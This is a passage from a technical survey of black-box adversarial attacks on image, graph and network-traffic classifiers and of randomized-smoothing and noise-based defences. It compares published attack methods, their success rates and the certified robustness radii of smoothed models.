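The search noise *s* stays fixed during a run, so the attack learns only the mean μ. In each round it draws *b* candidates, computes their losses, and standardises these by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. With standardised losses *L̂ᵢ* and step size η, the update is

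$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\frac{\eta}{bs}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\hat L_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

The mean moves towards the noise vectors that gave low losses and away from those that gave high ones. Li and colleagues ran up to 600 rounds of 300 candidates, or 180,000 queries per image, and adjusted the settings for images on which the attack failed.

The update resembles the NES estimate, but the two attacks apply the distance limit at different points. Ilyas and colleagues estimate a gradient first and then clip the image. Li and colleagues leave the mean μ unconstrained and clip every candidate before submitting it, so the loss already reflects the limit.

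Li and colleagues measured the effect of each change by adding them one at a time to the NES attack. Against a defence that combines adversarial training with a special encoding of colour values, the original attack succeeded on 42.3% of images. Clipping before the query raised the success rate to 54.7%, the hyperbolic tangent raised it to 83.3%, and standardising the losses raised it to 90.9%.

On ImageNet, *z* has only 3,072 numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and the attack enlarges it by interpolation. The approximate formula above gives a cosine of about 0.3 for 300 samples in 3,072 dimensions, compared with 0.04 in 150,528. However, the attack can only find perturbations that vary smoothly across the photograph.

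NATTACK averages the loss over Gaussian noise much as randomized smoothing averages the prediction. In both cases, the average changes gradually as the centre of the noise moves, even if the network's output jumps. This lets a defender prove that the vote can't change much within a short distance, and it lets an attacker estimate a usable gradient when the network doesn't have one.

The parallel is closest when the attacker draws plain Gaussian candidates with *s* = σ and doesn't clip them. The share that *f* misclassifies then equals the share of wrong votes in the smoothed classifier at the centre of the noise, so the smoothing theorem limits how fast that share can rise as the centre moves. This no longer holds with NATTACK's clipping, which moves candidates that would have landed far away back to the edge of the permitted set.

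### NATTACK against 13 defences

In 2019, Li and colleagues ran NATTACK against 13 defences published in 2018 and 2019. It succeeded on every attacked image against six of them and on more than 90% of images against another five. The table gives seven of the results. BPDA is a white-box attack that replaces unusable gradients with approximations.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack (%) | NATTACK success (%) | BPDA success (%) |
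|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 47.9 | 46.9 |
| Adversarial training of a Bayesian network | 79.7 | 75.3 | 48.3 |
| Adversarial training with encoded colours | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.1 |
| Denoising before classification (ImageNet) | 79.1 | 95.5 | 100 |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 77.8 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Random removal of activations | 93.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Random self-ensemble (RSE) | 91.4 | 100 | not tested |

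All seven tests used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 or 0.035, which is about eight or nine brightness levels. Rows without a label are for CIFAR-10. The attack started only from images the model classified correctly. The adversarially trained model classified 87.3% of images correctly before the attack, and the attack failed on 52.1% of those, so the model's accuracy under attack was about 45%.

RSE is the defence most like randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and to the inputs of later layers, then combines several noisy predictions. But RSE was published without a certified radius, and none of the other 12 defences was a certified smoothed classifier, so the results do not contradict any certificate.

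Even a certificate for RSE would probably have been compatible with NATTACK's 100% success rate. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 on a CIFAR-10 image allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.7. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) gives the noise that RSE adds to the image as 0.2. With 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, smoothing with σ = 0.2 can't certify an ℓ2 radius above 0.76 for any network. NATTACK could therefore search far outside any ball that such a certificate could have covered.

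NATTACK's success rate against RSE may also be overstated. The attack samples from its final distribution until the model misclassifies a candidate, so some successes may be one-off errors caused by a single noise draw.

The experiment shows that adding noise and combining predictions don't by themselves make a classifier robust at this distance. It also shows how unstable a robustness estimate is when it is based only on attacks. The white-box attack left the Bayesian network correct on 51.7% of the attacked images, and NATTACK reduced that to 24.7%. A later attack can lower such an estimate, but not a valid certified accuracy. Testing attacks on certified smoothed models requires separate experiments that compare the size of the perturbation with the certified radius.

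### One noise draw per query

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to each query and returns the scores for that one noisy copy. The attacker wants to know how the loss changes between *x* and *x* + *su*, but the model evaluates *x* + ν*v*₂ and *x* + *su* + ν*v*₁, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are independent standard Gaussian draws.

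If the loss is linear near the photograph, the attacker's step changes it by an amount proportional to *s*, while the two noise draws add an error proportional to √2ν. The protection therefore depends on the ratio ν/*s*. For a random search with Gaussian steps, the chance that the noise reverses the apparent effect of a step is

$$\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\nu}{s}\right).$$

| Defender's noise divided by attacker's noise | Wrong decisions about a step |
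|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 48% |

At 50%, the attacker would do as well by tossing a coin.

Qin and colleagues reach the same ratio without assuming linearity. For attacks that estimate gradients, their upper limit on the number of queries needed is proportional to (ν/*s* + 0.71)². The limit is about 6 times as high as for an undefended model when the ratio is 1, and about 230 times as high when it is 10. But an upper limit doesn't prove that the attacker needs that many queries. Their theorem on random search also gives only an upper limit, in this case on the chance of a wrong decision, so the evidence that the defence works comes from the experiments.

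The attacker chooses *s* and can reduce the ratio by taking larger steps. On CIFAR-10, with ν and *s* both at 0.01, the NES attack almost never failed. But steps that are too large hurt the attack, because the loss is no longer close to linear over that distance. On ImageNet, raising *s* from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. The defender therefore wants ν larger than any step the attacker can usefully take, but a large ν makes the model misclassify ordinary images.

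Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the network on noisy images to allow more noise, and also combined the defence with adversarial training. The comparison below uses CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. For this comparison, they tuned the step size and the number of repeated queries in the attacker's favour.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack (%) | NES fails (%) | Square fails (%) |
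|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6 | 5 | 12 |
| Noise of 0.05 after fine-tuning | 92.4 | 52 | 38 |
| Adversarial training | 89.5 | 81 | 50 |
| Adversarial training with noise of 0.05 | 87.4 | 84 | 73 |

Against a well-tuned attacker, noise of 0.02 gave almost no protection from these two attacks. Adversarial training gave far more protection, and adding noise as well helped mainly against Square.

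### Attackers who average

An attacker can also submit each candidate *M* times and average the scores. This divides the typical error by √*M*, so at a ratio of 10, about 200 repeats reduce the error to the size of the attacker's signal. However, the repeats leave fewer queries for new candidates.

Qin and colleagues measured the trade-off with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries per image and ν = 0.02. The table shows how often the attacks failed.

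| Attack | One answer per candidate (%) | Average of ten answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| NES, ImageNet | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Square, ImageNet | 35.3 | 17.1 |

Averaging repeated queries cut Square's failures by more than half but barely affected NES. This is probably because NES already averages over many directions, each with fresh noise, so querying a new direction helps at least as much as repeating an old one. Square compares each new score with the best one so far. If noise made that best score look better than it was, the attack rejects real improvements until another lucky draw beats it.

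NES also used a step of 0.001 here, a twentieth of the defender's noise. This partly explains its high failure rates. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, tuning the step and the number of repeats lowered the failure rate against the same noise level to 5%.

Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has a limit, because part of their error bound remains however large *M* becomes. The average approaches the loss of the noisy model, which can differ from the loss of the original network. Byun and colleagues illustrate this with the squared length of a vector, which is zero at the origin. Adding noise of standard deviation ν to each of *d* coordinates raises its average there to *d*ν², which is about 15 for a photograph with 150,528 values and ν = 0.01.

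This is a weak defence because the attacker doesn't need to know the original network's loss. The deployed system adds noise, so the attacker needs an image that the system misclassifies most of the time. The average over noise determines whether an image meets that condition.

### Very small noise

Byun and colleagues tested even smaller amounts of noise. Noise with ν = 0.01 reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.5%. It reduced the average success rate of six attacks, run with up to 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 limit of 5.0, from 87.9% to 10.0%. HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 99.6% to 8.4%. Noise with ν = 0.001 still reduced the average to 29.5%.

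Label-only attacks are especially sensitive to noise because they place their queries at the decision boundary. Noise of 0.01 changed the prediction 2% of the time on clean CIFAR-10 images and about 25% of the time on the images that four label-only attacks submitted. The noise therefore causes errors in both HopSkipJump's binary search and its estimate of direction.

To counter this, Byun and colleagues had HopSkipJump submit each candidate several times and take the most frequent label. The results are for CIFAR-10 with ν = 0.01 and an ℓ2 limit of 1.0.

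| Total queries | One answer per candidate | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% success | 18.2% (5 repeats) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 repeats) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 repeats) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 repeats) |

They conclude that limited query budgets make repetition unattractive. That is true at 10,000 queries, but repetition becomes the better choice as the budget grows. Raising the budget from 10,000 to 200,000 queries added only eight percentage points to the success rate without repetition, but more than doubled the rate with repetition, which was still rising. Against the undefended model, the same attack succeeded on 89.2% of images within 10,000 queries.

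The defence also failed against an attack that guided its queries with gradients from substitute networks. Noise in the target's outputs doesn't affect those gradients. Combining the noise with adversarial training cut this attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%.

Byun and colleagues distinguish their method from randomized smoothing, which uses noise with σ of at least 0.25 in the work they cite. Smaller noise limits the radius that smoothing can certify. With σ = 0.01, the certified radius can't exceed 0.038, even if 100,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same class. That is less than a hundredth of the ImageNet attack limit.

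### Noise inside the network

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) moved the noise from the image to the network's hidden layers. Their paper, *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (ICLR 2024), derives an arctangent formula like the one above, except that the chance of misleading the attacker also depends on how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the hidden layer compared with changes in the image.

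This lets the defender choose a layer where noise disturbs the attack a lot for a given loss of accuracy. In their measurements, the extra factor also tended to grow as an image moved towards an adversarial example, so the search gets harder as it progresses.

They compared the two placements on CIFAR-10, setting the noise so that each lowered VGG19's accuracy by about the same amount. The table shows the accuracy that remained after a Square attack with 10,000 queries.

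| Noise added to | Accuracy without attack (%) | Under attack, one answer per candidate (%) | Under attack, average of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image | 94.9 | 27.1 | 3.2 |
| Hidden layers | 94.9 | 58.4 | 23.1 |

Noise in the hidden layers was clearly better, but averaging removed more than half of its benefit without extra queries. With other networks, the two placements were often within a few points of each other.

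Nguyen and colleagues state that the defence leaves the original network's adversarial examples in place and only makes them harder to find. They count an attack on a randomised model as successful if the model's average output favours a wrong class, and they assume that small noise leaves the average output equal to the original network's output. Given this definition and assumption, every adversarial example for the original network is also one for the defended network.

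### Misleading scores without randomness

Averaging works because independent errors cancel. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that has no random errors to cancel, because it always gives the same answer to the same query. It alters the scores so that they point the attacker in a misleading direction.

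For each query, the defence runs the classifier and computes how its outputs depend on the image. It then works out how the scores would have to respond to small changes in the image to indicate a direction opposed to the true gradient. A numerical optimiser looks for class probabilities that come as close as possible to producing this response while staying within a set distance of the true probabilities. If the top class changes, the defence restores it, so the predicted label always stays the same.

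The main test used CIFAR-10 and a limit of 1,000 queries per image. The table compares the defence with input noise of 0.01.

| Attack | Success with no defence (%) | With input noise (%) | With gradient confusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, ℓ2 | 87.76 | 24.92 | 4.15 |
| Square, ℓ∞ | 99.38 | 80.52 | 30.71 |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 98.97 | 66.49 | 14.53 |
| Bandit, ℓ2 | 82.68 | 11.63 | 0.94 |

SignHunter and Bandit are two other score-based attacks. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the success rate of the Square attack in ℓ∞ fell from 97.90% to 33.83%. An earlier defence that also rewrites the scores did better, reducing it to 26.74%.

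Javeri and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how often the defence misleads a random search, which Qin and colleagues' theorem does not provide. For very small steps, the chance of a wrong decision is at least the angle between the true and apparent gradients divided by 180 degrees. In a sample of ten ImageNet images, many of the measured angles were near 50 degrees, which implies that at least 28% of decisions are wrong. But all the measured angles were below 90 degrees, so a small step along the apparent gradient still makes some progress, and the defence only slows the attacker.

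Two attacks designed to get around such defences succeeded against the vision transformer on 24.04% and 30.12% of ImageNet images. The first averages the answers to repeated queries, which doesn't help against a deterministic defence because the answers are identical. The second reverses direction when progress stalls. Neither was designed to undo this defence's change to the scores, so the results are little guide to how it would perform against an attacker who knows how that change is computed.

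The protection makes confidence scores less accurate. On ImageNet, the absolute changes in the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 for input noise. The computation also increases running time by about 15%.

Because the defence never changes a label, a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump gets the same answers as from the undefended network. Nguyen and colleagues observed this with the earlier score-rewriting defence. On CIFAR-10, a label-only attack left the undefended network with 6.4% accuracy and the defended one with 5.7%.

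### Hiding adversarial examples and ruling them out

Adding noise can disrupt an attacker's search without removing the adversarial perturbations. Suppose a linear classifier's decision boundary lies at a distance of 1.0 from an image, and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each query. An attacker who takes random steps with *s* = 0.001 will misjudge 48% of them and progress very slowly. But a perturbation of length 1.03 in the right direction still changes the prediction in 99.9% of queries, because the noise would have to push the image back by three standard deviations to prevent it.

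An attacker can find that perturbation in other ways. Taking larger steps reduces the noise relative to the signal, and repeating queries reduces the error. The attacker can also search on a substitute network, which may have a similar decision boundary, or compute the direction from the weights if they obtain them. The adversarial example is the same whichever method the attacker uses.

Slowing the search can still be worthwhile. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image classifier that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018, so an attack that needed a million queries per image instead of 10,000 would have cost $2,400 instead of $24. More queries also give the operator more chances to notice the attack. The amount of protection depends on the attacker's budget and method, which the defender doesn't control.

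Randomized smoothing doesn't remove the adversarial example at 1.03 either, because *g* makes the same predictions as *f* when *f* is a linear classifier with two classes. A vote over many noisy copies also makes the search easier than a single noisy answer does, and Qin and colleagues object to smoothing partly because the vote gives attackers more accurate gradient estimates. But with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, CERTIFY would typically return a radius of about 0.91 for this image. The defender then knows, apart from the small failure probability α, that no perturbation shorter than that radius changes *g*'s prediction, even if the attacker has exact gradients and unlimited queries.

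## Experiments with black-box attacks on smoothed classifiers

None of the 13 defences in the NATTACK experiments had a smoothing certificate. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) ran black-box attacks on classifiers that do have one. The certificate covers only the ideal smoothed classifier *g*, so they wanted to know how well the sampled classifier resists attacks in practice.

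### Three label-only attacks on ImageNet

The experiment used 200 random ImageNet photographs. Maho and colleagues smoothed the ResNet-50 image classifier at two noise levels. They also smoothed a version trained on noisy images, which tolerates more noise. The last column below gives the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies could certify at each noise level, with a failure probability of 0.001.

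| Base classifier | Smoothing noise σ | Accuracy lost (%) | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 12 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 0.25 | about 12 | 0.95 |

For comparison, they attacked ResNet-50 without smoothing and a version with adversarial training. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries per photograph, and each query returned only the class with the most votes. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT procedure, the vote could not end in an abstention.

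One of the three attacks was HopSkipJump, which spends most of its queries on estimating the direction of the decision boundary. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, had designed the second attack to spend none on this. SurFree starts from a misclassified image close to the boundary, at some distance *D* from the original, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random direction perpendicular to the line from the original to the current image. The line and the direction together define a plane.
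2. In that plane, draw the circle that has the line as its diameter, and query points on it at angles of 30, 20 and 10 degrees to either side of the line. A point at angle θ lies at a distance of *D* cos θ from the original.
3. If the model misclassifies one of these points, use a binary search to find the largest angle that still works, and continue from there. Otherwise, try another direction with slightly smaller angles.

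If the boundary crosses the plane in a straight line, the nearest misclassified point in the plane lies on this circle. An angle of 30 degrees shortens the perturbation by 13%, and 10 degrees by 1.5%. SurFree builds its random directions from the 8 × 8 pixel patterns used in JPEG compression, which worked better than random changes to single pixels.

Chen and Gu (2020) designed the third attack, *RayS*, for the ℓ∞ norm. RayS considers only directions in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount. It begins with all values moving up, then reverses the sign in one block of the image at a time, using smaller and smaller blocks. After each reversal, it makes one query in the new direction at the shortest distance that has produced a wrong class so far. If the model returns the correct class, RayS undoes the reversal. Otherwise, it runs a binary search for a shorter distance.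 Chen and Gu found that some defended models were up to 28 percentage points less accurate under RayS than under a standard gradient attack, so an attack that uses only labels isn't always weaker.

### Adversarial examples for a classifier that answers at random

Near the boundary of *g*, the sampled classifier may return "fire engine" on one call and "toaster" on the next. Maho and colleagues therefore define an adversarial example of level P_a as an image *x_a* that the sampled classifier gets wrong with at least that probability:

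$$\Pr\big[g_{\sigma,n}(x_a)\ne g(x_o)\big]\ge P_a.$$

Here *x_o* is the original photograph and *g*_σ,n is the sampled classifier with *n* votes. At level 0.5, the nearest such image lies on the boundary of *g*, which is at least the certified radius R away. A higher level requires the attacker to go further. Let *q* be the share of wrong votes at which a majority vote over *n* copies is wrong with probability P_a. The smoothing theorem limits how fast the vote share can change with distance, so the attacker needs a distortion of at least

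$$R+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

The extra distance is small and shrinks towards zero as the number of votes *n* grows. For a level of 0.8, *q* is about 0.62 with 10 votes, which adds 0.31σ, and about 0.54 with 100 votes, which adds 0.10σ. At σ = 0.15, these distances are 0.05 and 0.02.

To save queries, the experiments used a simpler test, which accepted an image at level 0.8 if at least 80% of the votes in a call were wrong. With 100 votes, this test is much stricter than the definition. An image whose true share of wrong votes is 80% must lie at least 0.84σ beyond the boundary. Raising the level still increased the distortions only slightly.

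### What the attacks found

The adversarial examples had distortions at least 30 times the certified radii. None of the attacks therefore came close to contradicting a certificate.

Larger smoothing noise gave little extra protection, although it allows larger certificates. The noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 was about as accurate and as hard to attack as the ordinary ResNet-50 at σ = 0.15. With RayS, the noise-trained network was easier to attack than the unsmoothed ResNet-50.

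A large certified radius needs votes from many noisy copies, but all three attacks found larger distortions when the classifier used fewer votes. Maho and colleagues recommend a small σ and few votes for a practical defence, and conclude that the settings that make a good practical defence often conflict with those that give large certificates.

That advice depends on why fewer votes helped. The smoothed classifier *g* is the same for every *n*, so using fewer copies doesn't move its adversarial examples. The definition of level P_a adds only a few hundredths to the distance, so nearly all the extra resistance must come from the attacks searching less well.

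### Binary search with unreliable answers

All three attacks use binary search to find the boundary along a line from the original photograph. If one answer is wrong by chance, the search discards the half of the interval that contains the boundary and never returns to it.

The zone of unreliable answers can be wide because the search line usually meets the boundary at a shallow angle. For example, if the boundary is flat and the attack's current distortion is 20 times the shortest distance to it, moving 1.0 along the search line brings the image only 0.05 closer to the boundary. With σ = 0.15 and a single vote, the classifier gives the wrong answer at least 10% of the time within 3.8 of the crossing point on either side. This distance shrinks to about 0.5 with 100 votes and to 0.05 with 10,000 votes.

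Maho and colleagues measured where binary searches ended on their smoothed classifiers and found that the endpoints clustered tightly around the boundary only when *n* was large. An inaccurate search affects HopSkipJump most. If the point it has found is too far from the boundary, the nearby images it queries to estimate a direction all get the same label, which sometimes made the attack crash. SurFree doesn't estimate a direction, but it does rely on a smooth boundary. RayS was the least affected, since the binary search it uses to shorten the perturbation isn't crucial to its progress.

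None of the attacks repeated queries to average out the noise. An attacker who calls a 10-vote classifier 100 times and takes the most frequent answer gets a result about as reliable as one vote over 600 noisy copies. Using few votes therefore protects the classifier by increasing the number of queries an attacker needs for each reliable answer. Adding noise once per query protects in the same way, and there the outcome depended on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step.

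PREDICT would abstain in much of the unreliable zone. That would stop the chance errors, but it could also help an attacker, because an abstention is a sign that the vote is close and the boundary may be near.

### What a thirtyfold gap can mean

A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example of *g*, while an attack gives an upper bound. If the certified radius is 0.2 and an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 6, the nearest one could be anywhere between those distances. The gap may be this wide because the certificate is very conservative or because the attack stopped far from the nearest adversarial example.

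The following calculation, which is not a published result, shows how large the attack's share of the gap can be. Suppose the base classifier is linear, so that the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary, apart from sampling error. If SurFree explored *k* random perpendicular directions and found the best angle in each, its distortion would be about

$$\sqrt{d/k}$$

times the true distance, where *d* is the number of colour values. At ten queries per direction, 2,000 queries cover 200 directions. For 150,528 values, the distortion would be 27 times the certified radius even though the certificate was tight. The real attack chooses its directions better than this, so its ratio should be lower, but a gap of 30 isn't strong evidence of a loose certificate.

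Tests in the SurFree paper suggest that the 2,000 queries, which were meant to bring out the attacks' full potential, were too few. In those tests, Maho and colleagues attacked 350 photographs on ResNet-18, a smaller, undefended network.

| Attack | Distortion of 5 or less after 500 queries (% of images) | After 1,000 (%) | After 2,000 (%) | Average distortion after 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
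| HopSkipJump | 7 | 9 | 13 | 3.48 |
| SurFree | 23 | 31 | 50 | 2.72 |

After 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump's distortion was still above 5 on 87% of the photographs, and both attacks were improving. SurFree's average distortion fell by a factor of 3.8, from 10.2 after 1,000 queries to 2.7 after 10,000. The formula for a flat boundary predicts a factor of 3.2 for ten times as many queries, so it describes SurFree's progress fairly well.

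Slow progress may also explain why a larger σ seemed useless. Raising σ from 0.05 to 0.15 increases the largest certifiable radius by less than 0.4, and an attack that stops several units from the original input could easily miss a change that small. An attack can also make the less robust of two classifiers look more robust. The noise-trained, smoothed network was easier to attack with RayS than plain ResNet-50, but RayS tries only directions in which every value changes by the same amount. A network can resist changes in those directions and still have an adversarial example very close by in another direction.

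The certificates are probably also conservative. Maho and colleagues used a gradient attack to find a point on ResNet-50's boundary for one photograph, then kept moving in the same direction. The smoothed classifier didn't change its prediction until about 4.0 beyond that point.

They attribute this to the shape of the boundary. If the region of wrong labels bulges towards the photograph, noise carries many copies sideways, past the bulge and back into the correct region. Each sideways direction contributes very little, but there are 150,528 of them. For a boundary with the same slight curvature κ in every direction, the boundary of *g* moves away by about κσ²*d*/2. At σ = 0.05, a curvature radius of 47 would move it by 4.0. The certificate can't include this gain, because it uses only the vote share and must hold for the worst boundary with that share. The result concerns a single direction,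 and the smoothed classifier may have a closer adversarial example in another.

An attack contradicts a certificate when it changes the prediction within the radius reported for that image. Khilji and colleagues confirmed such changes in the AuditVotes defence. To find these cases, researchers need to compare each image's distortion with that image's own radius and rule out chance errors in the vote, which they can't do from average distortions 30 times the radius.

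### Attacks built for random answers

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021), an attack that allows for the randomness, already existed when Maho and colleagues ran their tests. To show how fragile HopSkipJump is, the paper first takes a classifier for the MNIST handwritten digits and replaces a small share of its answers with random wrong labels. The figures give the median distortion relative to HopSkipJump's result without noise.

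| Wrong labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Asking three times helped, but it took more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump, which lost nothing.

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with a statistical model. It assumes that the probability of the correct class follows an S-shaped curve along the search line, with an unknown centre, steepness and rate of random errors. After each answer, it updates its estimates of all three and queries the point where the next answer should be most informative, so no single wrong answer can ruin the search. The search stops when ten more queries would save fewer than ten queries in the next step, which estimates the boundary's direction. PopSkipJump also uses the estimated noise to calculate how many samples that step needs to match its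 noise-free accuracy.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attack on 500 MNIST and 500 CIFAR-10 images with several randomized defences. One defence added Gaussian noise to the image and returned the label of a single noisy copy, without a vote. They measured the distance from each image to the point where the correct and the wrong class were equally likely, which under Gaussian noise is the boundary of the smoothed classifier *g*. They found distances close to those that HopSkipJump found on the same networks without noise, and concluded that the defences gave almost no extra robustness. However, the attack could need up to a million queries per image at high noise levels.

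Random answers don't prevent a label-only attack from finding the boundary of *g*, but they can raise the number of queries it needs beyond what the attacker can make. An attacker limited to 2,000 queries might do no better than the attacks in Maho and colleagues' tests. For an attacker without that limit, the distortions measured in those tests greatly overstate the protection from using few votes.

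*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) gives a more recent example of the same mistake in testing. It concerns attacks on scores that estimate whether a model's answer about an image is right. Smoothing seemed to stop perturbations designed for the unsmoothed system. But when the attacker averaged over the smoothing noise while designing the perturbation, the attack worked again in every case tested, though not all of the study's four models were tested this way.

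Newer label-only attacks still depend on a binary search for the decision boundary, which random answers disrupt. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), such attacks usually choose an initial direction, search along it for the boundary, and then refine the result. The paper considers budgets below 100 queries, which leave little room for repeating queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes attacks that take promising directions from substitute networks. The target's random answers don't affect these directions, so sampling may weaken such attacks less, although they still have to query the target to check their progress.

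### An attack that shrinks certificates

An attacker may also want to make a system's certificates useless without changing its predictions. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack for graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. Its main example is CoraML, a network of 2,810 machine-learning papers joined by 7,981 citations. The classifier assigns each paper to one of seven topics, and the attacker can add or remove a limited number of links.

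EvA is an evolutionary search that needs no gradients. It starts with random lists of links to change. In each round it scores every list, keeps the best ones, and combines parts of two good lists to make new ones. It also randomly replaces a few entries with links that touch nodes it hasn't yet managed to change. On an unsmoothed network for CoraML, changing 5% of the links around the attacked papers lowered accuracy from 81% to 53%. The best earlier gradient attack lowered it only to 66%, partly because a gradient describes very small changes to one link, while the attacker has to add or remove whole links that affect one another.

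For graphs, smoothing changes links at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. The experiment created each noisy copy by removing each existing link with probability 0.4 and adding each missing link with probability 0.001. The certificate guaranteed that removing any three links would not change a paper's predicted topic, but it did not cover added links. Certification depends only on the top-class probability, so a prediction is certified if that probability is above a fixed threshold.

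EvA tried to minimise the number of papers above that threshold. Gradient attacks can't optimise this count directly, because it stays constant under very small changes and then jumps. Drawing a full new set of noisy graphs for every candidate would have been slow, so the attack reused one set and redrew the noise only for the links that the candidate changed. This reuse isn't statistically valid for a certificate, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues recomputed the final certificates by the proper procedure.

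The attack substantially reduced the share of papers with a certificate. With a 5% budget, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of a simple classifier that ignores links and so can't be harmed by changes to them. The smoothed classifier's accuracy stayed the same, so a defender who checked only its accuracy on labelled papers would not have noticed the attack.

All the certificates were correct, but each applied to the graph the system received, and the attack changed that graph. A 5% budget allows roughly 75 changes, including added links, around the tenth of the papers used for testing, while the original certificates covered three removals. Most predictions still stayed the same, but with smaller majorities.

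An attack can also shrink the certified radius of an image. If an attacker moves the fire engine photograph by 0.3, the theorem guarantees that *g* still returns "fire engine", but the certified radius may drop from 0.58 to 0.28. A system that accepts only predictions certified at 0.5 would then reject a correct answer. Like forcing PREDICT to abstain, this makes the system less useful but doesn't cause wrong predictions. EvA's attack on graphs took many queries, though. With the default 500 rounds and about 100 candidates per round, it evaluates some 50,000 changed graphs, each with many noisy copies.

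### A consistency check on network traffic

The classifiers in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* are language models with eight billion parameters that take a description of network traffic and output the type of attack, if any. The defender adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. The CIC-IDS-2018 dataset has 14 such features, and the HIKARI-2021 dataset has 25.

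The adversarial examples came from a substitute model, so the attack never searched for errors of the smoothed classifier, which took a majority vote over 20 noisy copies of each input. The study reports accuracy under attack only for inputs that were classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy counts every earlier mistake and abstention as a failure. The study acknowledges that this difference partly explains why accuracy under attack was always higher than certified accuracy.

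The two measures become roughly comparable if accuracy under attack is multiplied by the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy, which was 79% for the CIC model and 88% for the HIKARI model. The norms also need converting. The attacks could change each feature by up to 0.05 or 0.15, so the matching ℓ2 radius is that limit times the square root of the number of features.

| Dataset | Limit per feature | Attack success without smoothing (%) | With smoothing (%) | Correct under attack, all inputs (%) | Matching ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius (%) |
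|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC | 0.05 | 16.0 | 8.6 | about 72 | 0.19 | 55.0 |
| CIC | 0.15 | 19.1 | 8.6 | about 72 | 0.56 | 0 |
| HIKARI | 0.05 | 4.0 | 1.6 | about 87 | 0.25 | 65.0 |
| HIKARI | 0.15 | 4.7 | 0.0 | about 88 | 0.75 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the sample size. With σ = 0.25 and 200 noisy copies, no input can have a certified radius above 0.46, so no certificate could cover the full attack budget of 0.15.

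At the smaller budget, gaps of 17 and 22 points remain. The study attributes the gap in its original figures to using only 200 copies, but its test with 1,000 copies doesn't support this as the main reason. In that test, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 rose from 67.5% to 68.1% for the CIC model and from 81.7% to 85.8% for the HIKARI model.

A weak attack is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. Even without smoothing, the transferred examples fooled the classifiers in at most 19.1% of cases on CIC and 4.7% on HIKARI. An attack that fails so often against an undefended model would probably also miss most errors of a smoothed one, including any inside a certified radius.

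## What gradient-based attacks show about the same certificates

Gradient attacks search much more efficiently than sampling attacks, so they are a useful benchmark. If gradient attacks find adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier *g* just outside the certified radius, then a sampling attack that finds them only much further away on a similar classifier has missed closer ones.

### Following the average gradient

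*g* returns only a class, so its output stays constant until the prediction changes and has no usable gradient. The attacker works instead with the network's scores, averaged over the smoothing noise. Each step of the attack has four parts:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise with the defender's σ to many copies of the current photograph.
2. For each copy, compute how the loss for the correct class depends on every colour value.
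3. Average these gradients and move the photograph a fixed distance in the resulting direction.
4. If the total perturbation is now longer than the permitted distance, shorten it to that distance.

Without the noise, this is projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack.

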